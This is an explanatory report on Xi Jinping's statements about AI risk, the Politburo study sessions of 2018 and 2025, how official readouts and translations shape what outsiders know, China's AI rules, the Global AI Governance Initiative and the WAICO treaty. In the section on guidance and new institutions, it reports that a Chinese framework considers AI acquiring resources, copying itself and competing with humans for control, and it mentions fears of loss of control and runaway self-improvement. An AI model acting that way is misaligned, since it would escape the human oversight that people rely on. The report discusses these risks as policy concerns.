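# Xi Jinping on AI risk and governance: his statements, the Global AI Governance Initiative and Chinese policy

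## How do Xi's words on AI become policy, and how far can the public record be trusted?

Xi Jinping has led China since late 2012. He is General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, President of the People's Republic and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. His Party post matters most for policy on artificial intelligence (AI), because the Party leadership sets the direction and the government under the Premier turns it into budgets, plans and regulations. The Party also has groups at the top of the ministries and committees inside universities, state firms and most large private technology companies. Officials therefore treat a general remark by Xi about AI as an instruction, and company managers treat it as a hint about where money and scrutiny will go next.

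Xi gave his fullest statements on AI at two closed meetings of the Politburo (the Party's top two dozen or so leaders) in October 2018 and April 2025, and in a public keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In October 2023 he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles for international rules. He has also raised AI with foreign leaders, most recently with Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. The record of these statements is uneven. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that before the Shanghai keynote, outsiders had seen only summaries of his richest speeches on AI.

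### The 2017 plan and the bodies that write the rules

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, and officials still work within it. The plan called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's best by 2020. By 2025, some of it was to lead the world, and China was to have a first set of AI laws and ethical norms. By 2030, China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. In his July 2026 keynote, published by the state news agency Xinhua as *Full text*, Xi (2026) put the country's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more. If these are the same firms that the plan counts as the core AI industry, which is not certain, China reached the 2030 target for industry size four years early.

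Several bodies regulate AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is both the internet regulator and a Party office, writes most of the binding rules on AI services offered to the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy, the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research and ethics review, and the National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning. Standards committees, especially the national committee on cybersecurity standards, turn broad legal duties into pass-or-fail tests for companies.

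The best-known product of this system is the set of interim measures on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies brought into force in August 2023. Companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the public in China must keep out prohibited content, respect personal data and intellectual property in training, and label synthetic images and video. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The measures do not cover research or internal tools. Enforcement has since tightened, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes to labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

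### From a speech to a ministry's documents

The Politburo study session of April 2025 illustrates how Xi's speeches are passed down to lower officials and institutions. At these sessions, the leaders hear an expert lecture on one subject and Xi then speaks. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* recorded that provincial leaders quickly declared their agreement in public. In May, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) put the official summary of the session third on a list of twelve compulsory readings for staff and students, eleven of which were reports of Xi's speeches, articles and activities. The optional readings included an essay by Gao Wen, the computer scientist who had lectured the Politburo in 2018, on how to understand Xi's remarks on AI. Even the Party committee of a provincial drug regulator, the Fujian Medical Products Administration, included the summary in its monthly study pack,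 *理论学习参考* (2025) ("Theoretical study reference").

Xi's phrases then reappear in government work. In April 2025 he asked for faster work on laws, policies, application standards and ethical norms for AI. Premier Li Qiang asked for improvements to the same four things, in the same order, when he led the cabinet's own study session on AI in February 2026, according to the State Council's account. Ministries sometimes quote a study session directly. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk gives the example of a 2021 industry-ministry document on blockchain that cited a 2019 session. The same writer notes that a July 2023 session on military governance came shortly before a purge that removed nine generals.

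None of this proves that Xi's words cause the rules, since officials have every reason to repeat them anyway. In DigiChina's *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, doubted that the April 2025 session would speed up rule-making much, because the standards bodies already had detailed work plans. They also noted that one of its most quoted demands, a system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, resembles mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025. Xi thus takes language from earlier policy documents as well as supplying it to later ones. The ChinaTalk writer likewise says that study sessions usually formalize and broadcast a view the leadership already holds.

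Xi's attention probably affects policy mainly by changing the order of priorities, and a statement from him can move a lot of money without anyone specifying what it is for. After the April session, Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) predicted a wave of central and local support for AI. It also predicted a good deal of waste, because local officials would back local champions without asking whether they had a future.

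### Which texts carry most weight

Xi's views reach the public in several kinds of text, and those closest to his own words are not the most binding on officials.

| Kind of text | Weight inside the Chinese system | Closeness to Xi's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | Highest; binds the whole Party | Low; a collective document |
| Summary ("readout") of a study session | High; guidance to all officials on one subject | Medium; a paraphrase of his speech |
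| Full speech | High before a Party audience, lower before a foreign one | Highest |
| Letter | Low; a mark of favour to a person or event | High, but short |
| Readout of talks with a foreign leader | Low at home, higher in diplomacy | Lowest; one side's edited account |

A single line in the decision of the Central Committee's Third Plenum in July 2024 commits the Party to oversight of AI safety. That line has more authority than any speech, but a committee wrote it, so it is weak evidence of what Xi personally thinks. His letter of praise to Andrew Yao, a celebrated computer scientist who has warned about AI risk, is more personal but has less authority. The ChinaTalk article treats the letter as an encouraging sign, but Xi may admire Yao's career without sharing all of his worries. Full speeches are the best available evidence of Xi's views because, although staff draft them, he chose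 to deliver them under his own name.

Outsiders see only part of what Xi says and writes. The Institute of Party History and Literature's *习近平新时代中国特色社会主义思想专题摘编* (2023), an official anthology of Xi's thought for Party members, draws 1,031 passages from more than 410 documents, including internal instructions and the comments he writes on papers sent up to him. Its editors say some of the passages had never been published before. Study-session speeches can also be published late. Xi spoke on culture at a session in 2024, and the Party journal *Qiushi* printed the speech in April 2025 as *加快建设文化强国* (2025) ("Accelerate the building of a culturally strong country"). A fuller text of his AI remarks may be published later too.

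### What a readout leaves out

A study session lasts about two hours and takes careful planning. According to the ChinaTalk writer, Party staff choose the lecturer and shape the lecture with him. One professor who spoke in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and a lecture can have three dress rehearsals. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who said that besides learning, the sessions serve to signal to lower officials, build consensus among top leaders, help advance policy and improve the leaders' image.

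Xinhua then publishes a summary. Its summary of the April 2025 session is about a thousand Chinese characters long. In the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the lecture and discussion take up two sentences, which state that Professor Zheng Nanning spoke and made suggestions and that the members listened and held a discussion. The summary omits what he suggested, who asked what, and whether anyone disagreed. Xi's remarks fill six paragraphs in the third person, each introduced by "pointed out" or "stressed", with no quotation marks. The culture speech in *Qiushi*, by contrast, is in the first person.

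An omission from such a text is therefore hard to interpret. Helen Toner of the same research centre observed in the DigiChina forum that the April 2025 readout does not mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence. She took this as a hint that the leadership did not want to emphasise these newer topics, at least in front of outsiders. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session still covered the risks of the most advanced systems. The readout is compatible with both views. It is good evidence of what the leadership wanted officials to hear, but it does not reliably show what the leaders discussed.

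Readouts of talks with foreign leaders have a further weakness, since each government writes its own. Full transcripts are rarely published, as the commentary site China-US Focus has noted. Semafor compared the two governments' statements after Xi and Trump met in May 2026 and found that only the White House mentioned Chinese investment and Iran's nuclear programme, while only the Chinese statement included a stark warning on Taiwan. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* found no reference to rare earths in China's readouts, although the White House had publicised Chinese commitments on them, and suggested that Beijing wanted to preserve its flexibility.

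Readouts can also overstate what was discussed. Graham Webster, the editor of DigiChina, argued that China's list of topics from an earlier US-China meeting was too long for a short conversation. Webster wrote that officials may have included them to signal the leaders' support for work lower in the bureaucracy. If only the Chinese readout mentions AI, the two leaders may have talked about it, or Beijing may only have wanted its own ministries to continue their work. The evidence is much better when both governments report the same point.

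### "Safe" or "secure"

Readers who rely on English translations also depend on how translators handle ambiguous words. The standard Party formula for AI is 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan, kekao, kekong*). *Kekao* means "reliable" and *kekong* means "controllable", but *anquan* means both "safe" and "secure", so each translator has to choose between them.

The choice between "security" and "safety" changes what the sentence seems to be about. When Xi used the formula in 2018, DigiChina's translators wrote "secure, reliable, and controllable". In the same sentence Xi called for safeguarding "national security", so an English reader will think of hackers, foreign powers and the Party's hold on society. When he used it again in April 2025, the CSET translators wrote of the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", which suggests accidents and unintended model behavior, the concerns of AI safety researchers.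 The Chinese words were the same both times, but a reader comparing the translations might conclude that Xi had moved from state security to AI safety. In an editor's note to the 2025 forum, Webster described translating the term as "challenging, rarely perfect" and dependent on context.

Official translators translate the same Chinese wording in different ways, even within a single speech. The Yunnan provincial foreign affairs office printed Xi's July keynote (2026) in Chinese and English together, which makes the differences easy to see.

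| Chinese | Literal sense | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 确保安全可控 | ensure *anquan* and controllability | "secure and controllable" |
| 筑牢安全底线 | firm up the *anquan* bottom line | "strengthen the line of security" |
| 发展和安全并重 | equal weight to development and *anquan* | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | *anquan*, reliable, controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |

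In the last row, the translators used two English words for *anquan* and dropped "reliable". The row above matters more for judging Xi's priorities. He balances development against *anquan* in the Chinese, but only the emphasis on safety remains in the English, so foreign listeners heard a more cautious sentence than Chinese listeners did.

"Controllable" is also ambiguous. Arcesati lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among its possible meanings. In the April 2025 readout, Xi also wants chips and basic software to be "independent and controllable" (自主可控), meaning free from dependence on foreign suppliers. His use of the word therefore doesn't establish whether he fears that AI systems might escape human direction. More specific wording, such as "loss of control" (失控) in the 2026 keynote, is better evidence on that question.

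Translations also contain clear errors. The Chinese text in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, includes an admission that China still has weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, but CSET's English translation omits that sentence. The ChinaTalk writer noticed that Xinhua's English service had changed Xi's "international public good" to a "global" one, which sounds more universal. Official English reports are also often much less detailed than the Chinese ones, as DigiChina's editors noted in 2018.

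### Other leaders who speak for China

Much of what foreigners quote as China's view of AI comes from people other than Xi. They include Premier Li Qiang, who heads the government; Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who sits with Li on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body; and Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who presents Chinese positions abroad. On 24 June 2026, Li told the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in China that the world could not ignore "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses", as The Star reported in *Li: AI governance needed* (2026).

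Xi's keynote came three weeks after Li's warning, and Arcesati identifies it as Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically. No Premier would contradict Xi on such a stage, so Li's sentence is evidence that the leadership found the phrase acceptable by June, but it does not establish that Xi had adopted it or that he gives it the same importance.

Ding had gone further at Davos on 21 January 2025. According to *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), published by the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, he compared AI to a car on an expressway whose driver dare not accelerate without trusting the brakes. In the same account, he called disorderly competition between countries a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. English quotations of Chinese leaders usually give a translator's wording, and China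 Daily (2025) quoted the remark about brakes in quite different English. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, cited Ding's warning and Xi's in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as signs that China is willing to cooperate. Both men's words are fair evidence of the Chinese government's position, but only Xi's are direct evidence of what Xi thinks.

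## What has Xi told the Party about AI risk, and what rules followed?

### One sentence on risk in 2018

Xi first set out a full position on AI to the Party leadership on 31 October 2018, at a Politburo study session on the state of the technology. Gao Wen, a Peking University computer scientist who sat on the committee advising the government on its 2017 AI plan, gave the lecture, and Xi then spoke mainly about growth and competition. In DigiChina's translation of the official summary, he called AI a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technology, urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" of research, and wanted China to firmly control the core technologies itself.

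He mentioned risk near the end, in a paragraph on using AI to improve people's lives. After asking for more AI in schools, hospitals, care for the elderly, government decisions and policing, he told officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks", protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable. He also wanted laws, ethical principles and research on AI's social effects. The summary doesn't identify a particular danger. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged that leaders who called for secure, reliable and controllable AI seemed to have national security and sovereign control in mind, not the technical safety of AI systems. The 2018 text fits that judgement, since nothing near the phrase concerns how an AI system might fail.

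### The response to ChatGPT

In late April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo included a sentence on AI in the statement from its quarterly meeting on the economy. It asked officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, to build an environment for innovation, and to attach importance to preventing risks. Jiang and Feng of the South China Morning Post translated the Chinese term as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work, and reported that China's leaders had gone public with their worries about it. That probably overstates the matter, because the term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover the chatbots already on the market, as Heide explained in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. The sentence also puts developing the technology before preventing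 risks.

Local officials read it as a call to build AI. Within weeks, the Beijing city government issued plans to pool and subsidise computing power for companies training large models and to give them better data. The plans also covered safety. Heide noted that the city wanted independent bodies to design tests for models and showed interest in "intent alignment", which means getting a model to do what its users want.

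A month later Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's national security commission. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) reported that the meeting stressed safeguarding "political security", the Party's term for its own hold on power, and improving the security governance of internet data and AI. The Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023) quoted an official newspaper's account, which called for assessing potential risks, safeguarding the people's interests and national security, and keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable. ChatGPT had made AI a higher priority for the leadership, but this wording repeats the 2018 sentence almost word for word.

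### The Third Plenum clause and its study guide

The Central Committee's Third Plenum adopted new language on AI safety in its July 2024 decision. The decision contains 300 reform measures, all due by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, and Xi attached a 21-page explanation. In the official English translation, one clause commits the Party to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

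The decision does not define AI safety, but the clause's position helps clarify the term. The clause is in the part on national security, in a subsection on "public security governance" that deals with disaster relief, food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The decision covers AI-generated content in a separate part. Sheehan concluded that the clause concerns large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics, and not politically unwelcome chatbot answers. That inference about the scale of harm is sound, but it does not show which kind of AI accident the drafters had in mind.

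Analysts turned to the official study guides, which explain a decision to Party members. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) quoted a guide that tells officials to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". According to the same guide, AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" and must always be controllable, and regulators should act before harm occurs. In the talk *AI Policy in China* (2024), Ng, a Concordia AI researcher, added that the official study materials refer favourably to the EU's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards.

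Nobody has shown that Xi wrote these passages himself. The Economist reported only that he was said to have edited the guide personally, and Ng described the materials as co-edited by Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee. According to CSIS, teams at two Party publishing houses, one under the Propaganda Department and the other under the Organization Department, also compiled a separate official question-and-answer guide to the same decision. None of these accounts names the person who drafted the passage on AI. An editor's credit suggests that Xi was content for Party members to read the passage, but it is weak evidence that the words or the worry are his own.

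The guide nevertheless became part of a debate in 2024 over whether Xi fears that AI could destroy or permanently overpower humanity. The Economist read the plenum as Xi's "clearest signal yet" that he took such fears seriously. It also cited his letter to Andrew Yao, who had said that AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. The same article described strong opposition. The science minister, Yin Hejun, had revived an old Party slogan to argue that development was China's greatest source of security, and most security officials thought falling behind America was the bigger risk. Sheehan found the official commentaries mixed. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations but no extreme risks, while an article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology". The 2024 texts show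 that the leadership had put AI among threats to public safety, but not that Xi expected a catastrophe.

Xi said little in public about the newest AI systems in 2024. In a brief remark at a study session on culture that October, he told the Politburo that with the emergence of technologies such as generative AI, China must balance development and *anquan* (safety or security). He was therefore using the term "generative AI" with his colleagues six months before their next study session on AI.

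### The study session of April 2025

That session took place on 25 April 2025. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, who works on computer vision and robotics. He helped found one of China's first AI research institutes in 1986 and later started a national competition for self-driving vehicles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. ChinaTalk's contributor found that Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and pointed out that people had used technology to cause disasters in the past.

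The headline of the official summary gives Xi's priorities as self-reliance and applications. He admitted that China was still weak in basic theory and core technologies, and asked for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. He wanted companies to lead innovation, working with universities and research institutes. He also wanted AI education at every stage of schooling, and government purchasing and tax policy to support the industry. In his newsletter Sinocism, Bill Bishop read the passage on chips as more bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia in China and good news for its Chinese rival Huawei.

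Risk takes up one of the summary's six paragraphs, about a tenth of the text. That is still much more than in the 2018 summary, based on the translations by DigiChina and CSET.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the session | "current status and trends of AI development" | "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI |
| Place of risk in the text | Part of a paragraph on people's livelihoods | A paragraph of its own |
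| Description of the risks | "potential risks" | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Action against them | Analysis and prevention | Systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Rules | Establish and improve laws, institutions and ethics | Speed up laws, policies, application standards and ethics |
| Standard formula | Secure, reliable, controllable | The same Chinese words |

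The English word "unprecedented" is a little stronger than Xi's Chinese wording. Xi paired opportunities that China has never had (前所未有) with risks that it has never met (前所未遇), and Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) translated the second phrase as "risks and challenges not seen before". He was describing the risks as new, without saying how large they are.

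Xi does not seem to have devoted another study session to AI since then. The People's Daily lists five more sessions that he chaired between June 2025 and April 2026, and the closest to AI in subject dealt with the online environment and the industries of the future. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) covers a further session on 30 July 2026, about the armed forces. The 2025 summary remains the main source for what he has told the Politburo about AI. He repeated its call for monitoring, warning and emergency response in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai.

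### How specialists read the 2025 summary

In DigiChina's forum on the session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the risk paragraph Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" and expected regulation to follow soon. Comparison with 2018 supports the first claim, because the description is new and Xi asked for specific mechanisms. But the terms for those mechanisms are standard in Chinese disaster management. The Third Plenum decision had already called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" in biosecurity, in the same subsection as its clause on AI. Xi's use of these terms is a real step because it treats AI as a hazard that officials should prepare for, though the terms apply equally to a wave of fraud and a system that escapes human control.

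Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI agreed that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document. But they concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. Their reading fits the text best, because everything in the paragraph except the word "unprecedented" follows earlier policy, and Xi named no specific technology or scenario.

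Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018, even though the technology had. She pointed out that language models and AGI were not mentioned. The omission looks deliberate, because the Politburo's 2023 sentence and Xi's own remark on generative AI in 2024 show that the leadership knew the newer terms. Toner also took the choice of Zheng, who does not work in the areas now booming, as a sign that these areas did not especially interest the Politburo, but this point is weaker. ChinaTalk's contributor noticed that both of the Politburo's AI lecturers have spoken publicly about risk. One of them, Gao Wen, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI, which argued that runaway self-improvement would be catastrophic without countermeasures. But he published it three years after his lecture, and by 2024 he was describing AGI as a distant possibility, so the lecturers' careers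 are poor evidence in either direction.

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, saw in the summary a strategy of winning through adoption, with no race to AGI. The headline and much of the text support her reading. But Xi also wanted breakthroughs in basic theory and "superiority" in the field, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the same summary as "game on for AI supremacy". The two readings are compatible if supremacy means the strongest industry and the widest use of AI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought Chinese policymakers tacitly favoured AGI so long as it was economically useful and had basic safeguards. The summary neither supports this view nor rules it out.

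### From speeches to rules

Chinese authorities have issued many documents on AI safety since 2024, but only some of them bind companies, and the sources show a direct link to Xi for only one.

| Measure | Date | Force | Link to Xi's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024; version 2.0 in September 2025 | Guidance | Documented for the first version, which implements his 2023 Initiative |
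| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | None | None documented; older than his 2025 speech |
| Revised national emergency plan | February 2025 | Directs officials | None documented; older than his 2025 speech |
| AI Plus policy | August 2025 | Directs officials | Inferred from the shared stress on applications |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Law | Inferred from timing and content |
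| 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | Directs officials | Inferred from nearly identical wording |

#### Binding law

The 2023 measures on generative AI, which predate all of these, still affect companies most. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, 238 of them registered that year. Before a launch, a company must test its model against a bank of questions and give the regulator access to it, and both the provincial and national internet authorities must approve. This is something close to a licensing regime for public chatbots. The tests mostly concern banned content, discrimination and commercial violations rather than catastrophic risks. Ng pointed out that regulators could add other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, without a new system.

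In October 2025, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. The article commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It is the clearest legal expression so far of what the plenum and Xi had asked for, but it sets no safety test that developers must pass.

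#### Guidance and new institutions

The AI Safety Governance Framework is much more explicit about extreme risks. The national cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024 to help carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The framework does not rule out that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to compete with humans for control", the China Media Project (2024) reported. It also lists leaks of state secrets, foreign efforts to block China's AI supply chain, and changes in attitudes to work, childbirth and education that might upset the social order. Concordia AI found that few of the framework's technical remedies address the most extreme risks. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a governing principle. The framework is still guidance, and companies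 do not break the law by ignoring it.

The China AI Safety and Development Association has even less formal power. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) called its creation a significant victory for Chinese policy experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but treated its influence at home as an open question. ChinaTalk's contributor thought it was mostly for talking to foreigners, and noticed that its papers in Paris mentioned "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic risks, two months before Xi asked for early warning systems. Any influence may therefore have run from the experts to Xi.

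#### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

Xi's call for applications has had more visible results than his call for safeguards. In August 2025 the State Council issued its policy on AI Plus, the campaign to put AI to use throughout the economy. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, described the policy as systematically promoting AI across society. The campaign predates Xi's April speech, since the Premier's work report mentioned it in 2024, but the speech probably gave it more weight.

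The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues the campaign. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) found that it mentions AI 30 times and that some passages on applications repeat the AI Plus document almost verbatim. The plan also provides for managing risk throughout an AI system's life, with "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". Xi listed the same three mechanisms in the same order in April 2025, which makes this the strongest of the inferred links. The only specific risks the plan names in that context are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, though it mentions AI's effect on jobs several times. It also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", which is cautiously worded but is some evidence against the view that China cares only about adoption.

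#### The missing AI law

China said in June 2023 that it planned to draft a general AI law, but it has shown little hurry to pass one. In 2024 the bill dropped off the working agenda because ministries disagreed about how to weigh safety against speed, according to The Economist, and a senior official of the legislature said he preferred to adapt existing rules. By March 2026 the legislature was promising only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, almost the same words as a year earlier. Concordia AI saw no sign that a comprehensive law was imminent and expected lawmakers to keep adding AI clauses to other laws. When Xi chaired the Politburo's economic meeting on 30 July 2026, the leadership asked officials to carry out AI Plus and improve "the governance system for artificial intelligence", according to Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026), whose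 sentence on AI does not mention a law.

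## What does the Global AI Governance Initiative propose, and what has come of it?

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his opening speech to the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of governments that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The text of the initiative is a government document that officials released separately the same day. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) links the initiative to Xi's three earlier sets of principles for the world, on development, security and civilisation.

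The day before, the United States had tightened its export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) described the initiative in its headline as "an open approach in contrast to US blockade". The timing was probably partly luck, since Beijing had planned the forum well in advance. But Washington had barred sales of the most advanced Nvidia chips to China in October 2022, so the drafters had a year to prepare their objections.

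China then took the text to the United Nations. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) sent it to the Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document under five agenda items. One of these was on the treaty against biological weapons, although the Initiative does not mention such weapons. Zhang did not ask for a vote. Circulation made the text an official UN document but gave it no legal force.

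### What the text asks for

China introduces the eleven paragraphs of proposals with "we would like to suggest the following", and nearly all of them begin with "We should". The Initiative has no deadline, no procedure for joining and no body to check compliance, so it does not bind any government or company.

In its official English version, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) calls for a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk. Developers should also make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it always under human control, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. National regulators and developers would have to do this work, but the text gives them little guidance because it doesn't define the risk levels, specify who should run the tests or describe a capability that would be too dangerous to release. On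 military AI, it calls only for a "prudent and responsible attitude", especially from major countries.

The text also says AI should be "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", which is the standard Party formula with "equitable" added for foreign readers. The ministry's spokesperson included testing by risk level, but not human control, when listing the core components on launch day. In 2024, China followed up the safety paragraphs domestically with the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework.

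The Initiative calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. In it, China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the obvious targets are the United States and the allies that join its chip controls. Only those countries could meet these demands, by lifting the controls. China itself could act on the Initiative's call to share AI on open-source terms, since its companies already publish many of their models.

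Under a related paragraph on national sovereignty, foreign suppliers of AI must obey local law, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems". A small state could cite this against foreign propaganda, including China's, and Beijing could cite it to defend its censorship against foreign chatbots.

China supports discussions within the UN on "an international institution to govern AI", and it wants developing countries to have more representation and more help. UN members would have to set up such a body. The initiative also favours decisions by consensus and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Under those conditions, a government could probably block any common safety rule it disliked, including one aimed at its own laboratories.

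### From a UN resolution to a treaty

China has pursued the Initiative's institutional demands further than the others. Most of its steps have been proposals or offers of help, and the only treaty is the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

| Date | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building | Recommendation |
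| September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All | Chinese plan and offer of help |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan; Premier Li Qiang proposes WAICO | Proposals |
| November 2025 | Xi promotes WAICO to Asia-Pacific leaders | Speech |
| July 2026 | 29 governments sign WAICO's founding agreement | Treaty, subject to ratification |
| November 2026 | China's legislature ratifies the agreement | First ratification |

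"Capacity-building" here means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use and regulate AI. China sponsored the 2024 resolution, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus with American support. A few months earlier, China had backed an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The two governments could therefore agree on general language at the UN even while in dispute over chips.

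In September 2025 the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group led by China and Russia, welcomed both the resolution and the capacity-building plan, according to GMT8 Press (2025). They also supported a central role for the UN. The translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists nine member states behind the statement, all of which have since joined WAICO. India, the group's tenth member, is not on the list.

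The July 2025 action plan has thirteen points, most of them about innovation, infrastructure, data and help for developing countries. On safety, it repeats the call for testing by risk level and adds a call to share information about threats. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Li presented the proposal for a new organisation at the same Shanghai conference. Xi took up the proposal in public on 1 November 2025, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) treats this as a step in the preparations. Xi had already closed his April 2025 remarks to the Politburo with the same language about the Global South and international public goods.

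### What WAICO is

Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its headquarters are to be in Shanghai. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, a foreign ministry spokesperson told Xinhua.

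The fullest account of the agreement comes from SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* explains that a Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups, and any state may join. WAICO has three priorities:

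- training, joint research and wider access to AI for developing countries;
- matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and building open-source projects together;
- supporting the UN's own work on AI and development.

The published accounts mention no power for WAICO to inspect or test models or to punish a member. The agreement lists safe and trustworthy AI among its aims, but WAICO looks much more like a development agency than a regulator. In August 2026 its leadership was still unsettled, and outsiders knew little about its funding. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later the foreign ministry was still promising to get the organisation running.

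By SESEC's count, 16 of the first 37 members are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam. The United States, Japan, Britain and every EU country are missing, and so are several large or influential developing countries, such as India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's land and people. That is too high for population, since the members have roughly 3.3 billion people, about two-fifths of the world total. China accounts for more than 1.4 billion of them.

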